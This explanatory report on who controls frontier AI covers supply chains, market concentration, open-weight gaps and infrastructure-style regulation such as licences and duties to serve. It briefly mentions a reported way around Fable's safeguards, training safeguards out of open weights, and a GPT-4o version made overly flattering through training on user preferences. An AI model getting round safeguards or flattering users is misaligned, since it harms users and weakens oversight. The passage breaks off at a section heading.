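# Who controls frontier AI: infrastructure-style rules, interoperable obligations and fragmented national regimes

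## What control of frontier AI means, and three ways to regulate it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These currently include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates collected in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), and nearly all of them come from firms in the United States and China. Governments have started to regulate these models mainly because they fear what people could do with them, or what the models could do unsupervised. The usual examples are cyber attacks and biological weapons. But safety rules also affect who can build the models, use them and withdraw access to them. For example, a licence whose terms only five firms can meet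 keeps out a careless sixth firm, but also protects the five from competition.

### The layers of supply

A chatbot on a phone depends on a long line of suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations. It defines one organisation as upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip companies are far upstream. Nvidia and AMD design processors, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. Data centre owners, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, come next and rent out the processing power, or compute, needed to train and run models. Developers use that compute to train models, and application builders put the models into products, from coding tools to hospital software.

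Suppliers at any layer can cut off their downstream customers, and governments can intervene at every layer. Governments usually control chips through export licences. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A firm that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported new rules against remote use of advanced American chips and servers. Companies can also ration scarce capacity, set licence terms, or decline to serve a customer or a whole country, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

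The supply chain starts even further back, with minerals. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a chokepoint like this one matters because its owner can refuse to supply the input, not because of the input's price. If an input costs *p* per unit and a product needs *x* units of it, the input's share of the product's unit cost *C* is θ = *px*/*C*, and a 1 percent rise in *p* raises *C* by about θ percent. If gallium accounted for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1 percent, but the chip still could not be made without gallium.

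Cloud companies can also refuse service by suspending an account, cutting a customer's allotment of processors or declining to run a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these measures as highly feasible and already in wide use. But a customer can move to a provider in a country with laxer rules, and cloud companies can't apply these measures to machines that the customer owns. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic hardware data would probably be enough for a cloud company to tell that a customer is training a frontier model and how much compute the job has used, but not what data goes into it. The paper therefore recommends that governments use cloud companies as inspectors and, in some cases, as enforcers.

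Further downstream, a model developer can cut off an application builder's access to its service, and the builder can cut off its users. Dependence also runs in the other direction. American chip designers need Asian factories, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes cutting off foreign customers expensive. Some companies are vertically integrated, meaning they operate at several layers. Google, for example, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications. Cen and colleagues therefore treat these relationships as a network, which includes loops such as company A investing in B, B in C and C in A.

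### Four powers, and two tests

Control of a frontier model means having four powers: to build it, to grant or withhold access to it, to set conditions on its use, and to change it or shut it down. One company can hold all four but often doesn't, and who holds them depends a lot on how the developer releases the model. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer of a *closed* model keeps that file private, so others can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner's. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

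Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so most people who want to run the model have to rent the machines. A hospital in France, for example, might run a copy on an American company's cloud. Moonshot had the power to build the model, which the hospital could never have trained itself. Moonshot could no longer withhold the weights after releasing them, but the cloud company can still refuse to host them. Moonshot's licence and the cloud company's terms of service both set conditions on use. The hospital can change the model as it likes and could even train out the safeguards, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider a drawback of open weights. The cloud company can quickly shut the model down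 by suspending the hospital's account, but the hospital can move its copy if it finds somewhere else to run it.

Woodward and Rogoyski call open models a hedge that no producer government can switch off, which is true of the weights but much less true of rented computers. They partly acknowledge this by advising governments to keep both the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them. They note reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Such restrictions could greatly affect what an American cloud company is willing to host, even though they would not affect a copy on a disk in Paris.

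The closed model is a harder test, because for most of its life the developer seems to hold all four powers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as a licence requirement and report that legal commentators saw it as the first use of export controls on access to a running model, rather than on chips or weights. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the developer and the platforms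 could not avoid it.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the order. The government was concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards that, according to reports Woodward and Rogoyski cite, exposed the ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Who was right hardly matters for the question of control. The order took effect the same day, while the dispute was unresolved, and the government neither had nor needed direct control of the machines.

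Access returned in stages, first for a small group of approved American users and then worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, and that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. So the government gained a say over the models' conditions of use as well as access to them, while the company kept the power to build them. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

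### Concentrated markets and concentrated power

Market shares can be a misleading measure of who controls frontier AI. The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Akimitsu calculates a score of about 1,150 for frontier models, using one platform's usage data. The market looks fairly competitive by this measure, since the score is well under the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market.

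That figure measures market concentration, meaning how few sellers share the sales. Concentration of power means how few actors can exercise the four powers, and the two can differ completely. If ten equal developers all rented from one cloud company, the model market would score 1,000, but the cloud company could stop all ten. The Commerce Department has no share of any AI market, yet it withdrew two models worldwide. Conversely, the publisher of an open-weight model that everyone had downloaded might dominate usage but be unable to withdraw any copy. Concentration can also be counted by country instead of by firm, since a government's reach covers every developer on its territory. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of frontier developers is above 5,000.

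Market shares give some indication of prices and of how easily a customer can switch, but they are poor evidence of who can turn a model off.

### Three designs for regulation

Ways of regulating frontier AI differ in their effect on control depending on whether they either restrict who may operate or single out certain operators for special treatment, and on whether compliance in one jurisdiction counts in another.

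If the answer to the first question is yes, the rules are **infrastructure-style rules**. They borrow licences, duties to give customers access, separation of businesses and standing supervision from the law of utilities, networks and banks. If the answer to the second question is yes, the rules are **interoperable obligations**, duties that lawmakers draft or authorities recognise so that one act of compliance counts in several jurisdictions. If the answer to the second question is no across several jurisdictions, the result is **fragmented regimes**, national or state rules that differ in scope, duties or enforcement and do not recognise one another. Fragmentation describes the relationship between two or more statutes, so the term cannot apply to a single one.

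These categories are analytical, and a court would not recognise them. They overlap because the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other.

| | Compliance also counts abroad | Compliance counts only at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule restricts or singles out operators** | An aircraft's certificate of airworthiness | The US licence requirement of June 2026 |
| **Rule sets general duties** | One safety report that several authorities accept | A separate report for each authority |

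Aircraft certification shows how two designs, licensing and mutual recognition, can combine. An airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it before it may fly internationally, so the certificate is a licence. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the other member countries must accept that certificate if the standards behind it meet an agreed minimum.

Each design changes who holds the four powers. A licensing authority takes over part of the power to build or release a model, and an access duty takes away an owner's power to turn customers away. Recognition requires a government to rely on a foreign inspector's judgement about a model its citizens will use. If governments don't recognise each other's inspections, each keeps a veto within its own territory, and developers can choose where to launch.

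"Interoperable" can be confusing here because it also has a meaning in computing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical from regulatory interoperability. Technical interoperability connects systems, so that one company's software can exchange data with another's. Regulatory interoperability is intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries write the same standard into their laws. Either can exist without the other, so two chatbots may exchange data while their developers file different paperwork in every country. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes using technical interoperability to increase regulatory interoperability, through a shared, machine-readable format for describing AI risks that would sit alongside existing law. A common format would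 make reports easier to compare, but it would not oblige any authority to accept them.

Recognition also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for judging a country's capacity in this area, including whether its accreditation body has joined a mutual recognition arrangement, whether it has signed a memorandum or joint statement involving AI, and whether it has taken part in joint investigations since 2024. Of these, only the accreditation arrangement comes close to making one country's certificate valid in another, and a joint statement may not reduce developers' paperwork at all.

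### Compute thresholds

Any rule for frontier models must define which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in arithmetical operations, above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's threshold for models that may pose "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ operations, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have set one ten times higher. These thresholds are based on scaling laws, the finding that models tend to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models for closer attention, such as capability tests and incident reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) mentions another version, based on who possesses large computing infrastructure, whatever they do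 with it.

Compute is appealing as a threshold mainly because it is easy to measure. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are, and warns against using it directly for high-stakes decisions. A threshold also complicates the sorting above, since any law with one singles out some developers. Such laws are best sorted by what they require of developers above the threshold. A law that makes every developer over 10²⁶ operations publish a safety plan still leaves anyone free to operate, while a licensing law bars developers from operating without permission.

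Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think training-compute thresholds are becoming less useful. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that improved through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and extra computing time spent on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. They would rather regulate companies selected by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. This would cover a large laboratory whatever technique it adopted next, but a small firm that adapts somebody else's powerful open-weight model might spend too little to be covered.

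They also doubt that training compute is as easy to count as it looks. Each state can decide for itself, for example, whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or whether a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point counts twice. A model could therefore fall under the law in one state and outside it in the next, even though both statutes set the same compute threshold.

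## How concentrated frontier AI already is, and why

Frontier AI was already concentrated before governments began to regulate it, so a rule's effect on control is the change it makes from that starting point. Concentration varies by layer. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. About four developers make the best models, but followers usually match any given model within months.

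### Chips, cloud and compute

Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in February 2024. That figure leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it overstates Nvidia's share of AI computing as a whole. Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

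Those customers are mostly the big cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Google owned the most because of its own chips. The 71 percent includes capacity that Google and Meta keep for their own laboratories, so it is not a share of cloud sales.

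Many developers own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 that cover research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
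| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone used about 10 to 15 percent, so a newcomer can still find machines to rent. This may not last, because Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow a lot within a few years.

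The compute used to train a single model varies much more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks both figures as speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which is less than an eightieth of Grok 4's total and below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Yet Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index (148.2 against 147.4, well within the margin of error).

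### Model use and the concentration index

Figures for model use depend heavily on what one counts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models. The paper counts traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 percent of this traffic in January 2025, 62 percent a year later and 23 percent in July 2026. Their traffic grew almost fortyfold over those eighteen months, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but traffic to other models there grew much faster.

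OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models, and the figures leave out what developers sell directly. Revenue is far more uneven. Moonshot was earning about $300 million a year in June 2026, while *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual rate above $65 billion in August.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, can show how losing one firm affects a market's concentration. Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm leaves and the others end up with 45, 33 and 22 percent, the index rises to 2,025 + 1,089 + 484 = 3,598. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which falls from 3.3 to 2.8. A costly rule that drives out one small developer could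 have this effect.

The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the five developers in the table were the whole market for AI compute, their shares would give an index of about 2,220, well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. But they use less than half of all AI compute, so their shares of the total would add fewer than 560 points to the index.

### The argument for a natural monopoly

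A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two firms could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to the total output Q.

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra did not think frontier AI was a monopoly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had taken 69 percent of generative AI spending, but within a year 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. But they worried because digital platforms had gone through a similar phase, in which many firms lost money until one or a few took over. Their argument that AI could follow the same path has four main premises.

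One reason frontier AI is concentrated is that models are expensive to train and cheap to use. If training costs F and each answer costs c, a single firm supplying Q answers spends F + cQ, while two firms that split the market spend 2F + cQ because each must train its own model. If all developers together earn M above their running costs, at most M/F of them can recover the cost of training, and that limit falls whenever F grows faster than M. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly triples every year, but they leave open whether F or M will grow faster, since better models also attract more customers.

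Another premise is that user data improves models, so the developer of a popular model can train on more conversations, improve the model and attract still more users. But the two economists think this loop is weaker than on social networks, because user data is not the main source of improvement in models. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that extra data can favour the firm that is behind, if each additional batch improves a model much less than the last.

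Vertical integration could shut rivals out. A company that sells both compute and models can deny compute to a competing developer, or build its own model into products people already use, such as office software. The main example in 2024 was Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models. OpenAI has since added other suppliers, which has weakened Microsoft's leverage. Google, however, rents compute to Anthropic, has invested in it and competes with it. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also lower prices, because an integrated firm adds one mark-up where two separate firms would add two.

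The remaining premise is that AI speeds up AI research. If one laboratory's internal models are better at programming than its rivals', it finishes its next model sooner, and that model helps it build the one after. In the extreme case, the leader gets so far ahead that nobody can compete with it. The lead grows this way only if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

### The case against

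Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three or perhaps three and a half frontier competitors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe xAI. They still argue that the industry is not a natural monopoly, citing three structural features.

The most important is fast following. Performance improves as a power law of training compute, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute than the last. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute and the exponent is only illustrative. A follower that uses a tenth of the leader's compute then has an error only 12 percent higher. Better methods also help followers. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months.

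This is compatible with the rising costs that worry Korinek and Vipra. If frontier spending triples in a year while the cost of matching last year's frontier falls to 35 percent, a follower one year behind pays roughly a ninth of what the leader pays. Much of the dispute about costs is therefore about whether the market includes only the three or four best models or also the ones just behind them.

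Goldstein and Salib exaggerate how quickly the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with GPT-4. They write that DeepSeek overtook GPT-4 just a year after its release, at a tenth of the cost. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 21 months later. DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost of about $5 million also excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can now train a model of that quality for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research.

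They also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. On their rough figures, a model like GPT-5 costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. If two firms each trained such a model and split those users, they would spend $7 billion in total instead of $6 billion. One firm is still cheaper than two, so this is strictly a natural monopoly unless the cost per answer rises as a firm grows. But a sixth more in costs seems a modest price for having a competitor, so whether the market counts as a natural monopoly matters less than the size of the training cost, F.

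The second feature is reinforcement learning, which since late 2024 has replaced training on ever more human-written text as the main way to improve models. Developers build virtual environments full of problems with checkable answers for the model to practise on, so conversations with users matter little. Goldstein and Salib think that too much user data can even do harm. In 2025, training on user preferences helped make a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it became less useful. The two sides largely agree here, since Korinek and Vipra already thought user data was secondary. Taboga gives user data more weight, because a company gets customers' corrections and signs of satisfaction only by serving them, and a rival can't simply buy such a record.

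With the third feature, market power as a reward for innovation, Goldstein and Salib accept some concentration and defend it. Following the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that firms innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a lead. A frontier developer earns high profits for a few months until followers compete them away, and then it has to build something better. Goldstein and Salib therefore oppose utility-style price regulation. They add that models differ in style and strengths, so some customers will pay for two or three. These are reasonable arguments about prices and quality, but they have little bearing on who can turn a model off.

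Goldstein and Salib set vertical integration aside and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. But they point out that integration can create competition, as when Google's own chips challenged Nvidia. Their three features also do little to weaken the premise about AI research. The two sides' main factual disagreement is whether followers will keep catching up.

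### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best available models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better, so an open model could count as a match even with a slightly lower score. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

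Followers have generally been slower in cyber security, one of the fields that worry governments most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a smaller gap on 70 narrow hacking tasks, where the earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. In 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

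All of these comparisons use released models, or at least models with public scores. Leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch AI warns that its figure may understate the true gap. If a closed developer keeps a finished model to itself for three months and its open rival releases immediately, a public gap of four months is a true gap of seven. How long developers wait is unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, and some commentators took this as a sign that American developers keep finished models in reserve. Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

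Unreleased models matter most for the premise about AI research, because a laboratory can use them to build their successors long before anyone else sees them. A stable gap in months would not disprove that premise either, because the same gap means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to 2.2 months, the leader could handle tasks four times as long as a follower still 4.4 months behind. But Mozilla finds that open models are currently improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, so the public data show no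 runaway lead yet.

Followers may also depend on the leaders' cooperation, or at least on their failure to prevent copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data.

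Taboga doubts that distillation is enough for long tasks. If a distilled copy has a small probability ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, it departs at least once in T steps with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 1 percent, this probability is about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. A copy trained only on the original's successes may not be able to recover after a departure. Where followers do rely on distillation, a closed developer that blocks it gains some control over models it doesn't own.

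### What two Chinese releases did to the market

A model that comes close to the frontier doesn't necessarily take the leaders' customers. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared two tests of this, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 eighteen months later. Both models had open weights and were close to the frontier. He recorded share price changes from 24 to 27 January 2025, when investors reacted to R1, and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for Kimi K3.

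The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent after both R1 and Kimi K3, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0 and 3.1 percent. But the heaviest losses fell on different companies. Nvidia lost 17.0 percent after R1 and only 4.6 percent after Kimi K3. In July 2026 the biggest losers were two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), down 35.1 percent, and MiniMax, down 17.1 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have large businesses to sell them through, lost about 1 percent each.

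Taboga explains the difference by price. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs, so investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost $3, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But Kimi K3 was less than half as fast as Sol and used about twice as many tokens as a typical model, so it saved only 29 percent on a standard set of tests, which cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with Sol. Investors saw one more supplier at roughly the existing price, and the companies with most to lose were those selling similar models and little else.

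This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga reports raw price changes and does not try to isolate the effect of either release. He also has no share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax in January 2025, which weakens the contrast between the two episodes. Their shares might have fallen just as sharply after R1 if investors had been able to sell them.

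Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and achieved roughly 90 percent of the closed models' performance, so customers were evidently paying for something besides capability. Taboga lists what they would have had to give up or rebuild if they switched, such as their chat history and their connections to other software. Banks and hospitals also want a supplier they can hold liable, which they don't get by downloading an open model.

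These switching costs slow customers down but don't lock them in permanently. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The four American developers' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 62 to 23 percent in only six months, although switching is easiest on that marketplace.

Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model.

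## Regulating AI developers and cloud providers as infrastructure

In July 2026 Moonshot had a popular model but too few machines to run it. The talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compares this to a coal mine in the 1880s that had plenty of coal but no railway willing to carry it at a fair price. In this comparison, chips are the coal and cloud computing is the railway.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want to regulate AI under the law of networks, platforms and utilities, their name for the rules American lawmakers applied to railways and later to telephones, power companies and banks. They want these rules in place before abuses occur because they expect many antitrust suits to fail. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court heard a complaint that AT&T charged rival internet providers high wholesale prices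 for its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell to these rivals at all, and therefore no duty to treat them equally.

Infrastructure rules can have opposite effects on newcomers. *Entry-restricting* rules, such as licences, bar anyone from operating without permission, which also protects companies already in the market. *Access-forcing* rules, such as a duty to serve every customer, help the owner's customers and rivals by limiting what the owner can do with its property, but the owner still runs the infrastructure. Rules that separate businesses do some of both, because they open a market to others by barring certain companies from it.

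| Tool | Power it affects | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Entry licence | Building or releasing a model | The licensing authority and firms that already have a licence |
| Duty to serve | Withholding access | Customers, and whoever settles their disputes |
| Separation of businesses | Building models, for companies that sell compute | Independent developers |
| Price regulation | Setting conditions of use | Customers and the price regulator |
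| Supervision | Changing or shutting down a service | The supervisor |

### Licences

A national bank in the United States needs a federal charter, under a system that dates from 1863. Earlier charters did more than screen applicants. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures chartered turnpikes, canals, railways and banks as monopolies. According to research that Narechania and Sitaraman cite, legislators dealt with monopoly prices by restricting shareholders' voting rights, which gave more power to owners who also used the service.

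Most proposals to license frontier developers date from 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Both plans would have applied to newcomers as well as to OpenAI.

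A third proposal from 2023, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, would have required only platforms that were already dominant to hold a licence, which a new agency could have revoked for repeated serious misconduct. According to Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), the bill would probably have covered Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the three largest cloud businesses. Small competitors would not have needed a licence, so the requirement would have given the state power over the incumbents without shielding them from competition.

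Congress passed none of these proposals. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower successor, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

How much control a licence gives the state depends on how much discretion the issuing authority has. A driving licence goes to everybody who passes the test, so the examiner has little say over who drives. New York City capped its taxi medallions, so existing owners gained from every medallion the city did not issue. Licences for frontier AI could follow either model. The licence requirement the US government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 left officials a great deal of discretion, since they introduced it in an afternoon and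 lifted it after Anthropic agreed to new commitments.

Cloud companies face no restrictions on entering the market today, according to Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre. His draft bill would add two limited restrictions. Citizens, companies and governments of adversary countries could not hold 25 percent or more of a cloud company's shares, profits, assets or board seats, and cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks already do.

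The second rule is based on a 2024 Commerce Department draft, which would also have required cloud companies to report the training of large models. Ramzanali would drop that requirement, after civil society groups objected that it was hard to administer and did not address proven risks. Under his plan, the government would therefore know who rents computing power but not which customers are training a frontier model, although Heim and colleagues consider cloud companies well placed to report this.

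### Duties to serve

English courts have required innkeepers to take in travellers since at least the fourteenth century. Lawyers call the equivalent duty for transport and communications *common carriage*. It usually obliges a business to serve everybody who asks and to treat similar customers alike. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates, publish them, and stop discriminating between customers.

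*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a similar rule for developers that sell access to their models through an API, the interface that lets another company's software use a model. A developer could not unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in access, speed, price or quality, and would have to count its own applications among those customers. It could still charge more for faster service and refuse criminals, adversary nations and customers who pose a security risk.

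The main example is Windsurf, a startup whose software helps programmers write code with AI. In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some of its Claude models. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

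Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, a different company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf now offers Claude again.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented the cut-off. But this depends on whether a company about to belong to OpenAI is similarly situated to Anthropic's other customers. A regulator or a court would have to decide, probably long after the five days had passed. Someone would also have to judge when the exception for security risks applies, since a developer could use it to turn away a rival, and a regulator that reads it too narrowly could force a developer to serve somebody dangerous. A duty to serve therefore gives the state part of the power over access, although it is meant to benefit customers.

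Ramzanali would ban several practices by cloud companies, including private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, free credits for startups, and priority for preferred customers when chips are scarce. The Federal Trade Commission found that one of the big cloud companies had already given such priority, putting a large AI developer it partnered with ahead of a startup for access to leading chips.

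The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes how credits and fees can trap a customer. A startup with free Amazon credits builds its product with Amazon's tools and moves its data there. It later wants to offer its users GPT-5 and Gemini as well as Claude, but Claude is the only one of the three on Amazon's model service. The startup considers moving to Microsoft and finds that Amazon charges a fee to take the data out.

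In 1996, the US Congress addressed a similar problem by requiring telephone companies to let departing customers keep their numbers. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API as the AI equivalent, so that a developer could switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting much software. A supplier could still cut a customer off under such a rule, but the threat would be less serious because the customer could leave quickly.

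The European Union could already impose duties like these on cloud companies under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for "gatekeepers" and lists cloud computing among the services it covers. But at the time of Manganelli's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (2026), the Union had not designated any of the large cloud companies as a gatekeeper for cloud services. Manganelli attributes this to the act's design, which suits platforms that stand between two groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, rather than cloud companies, which operate at one stage of a supply chain.

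### When a provider gains by degrading its rivals' service

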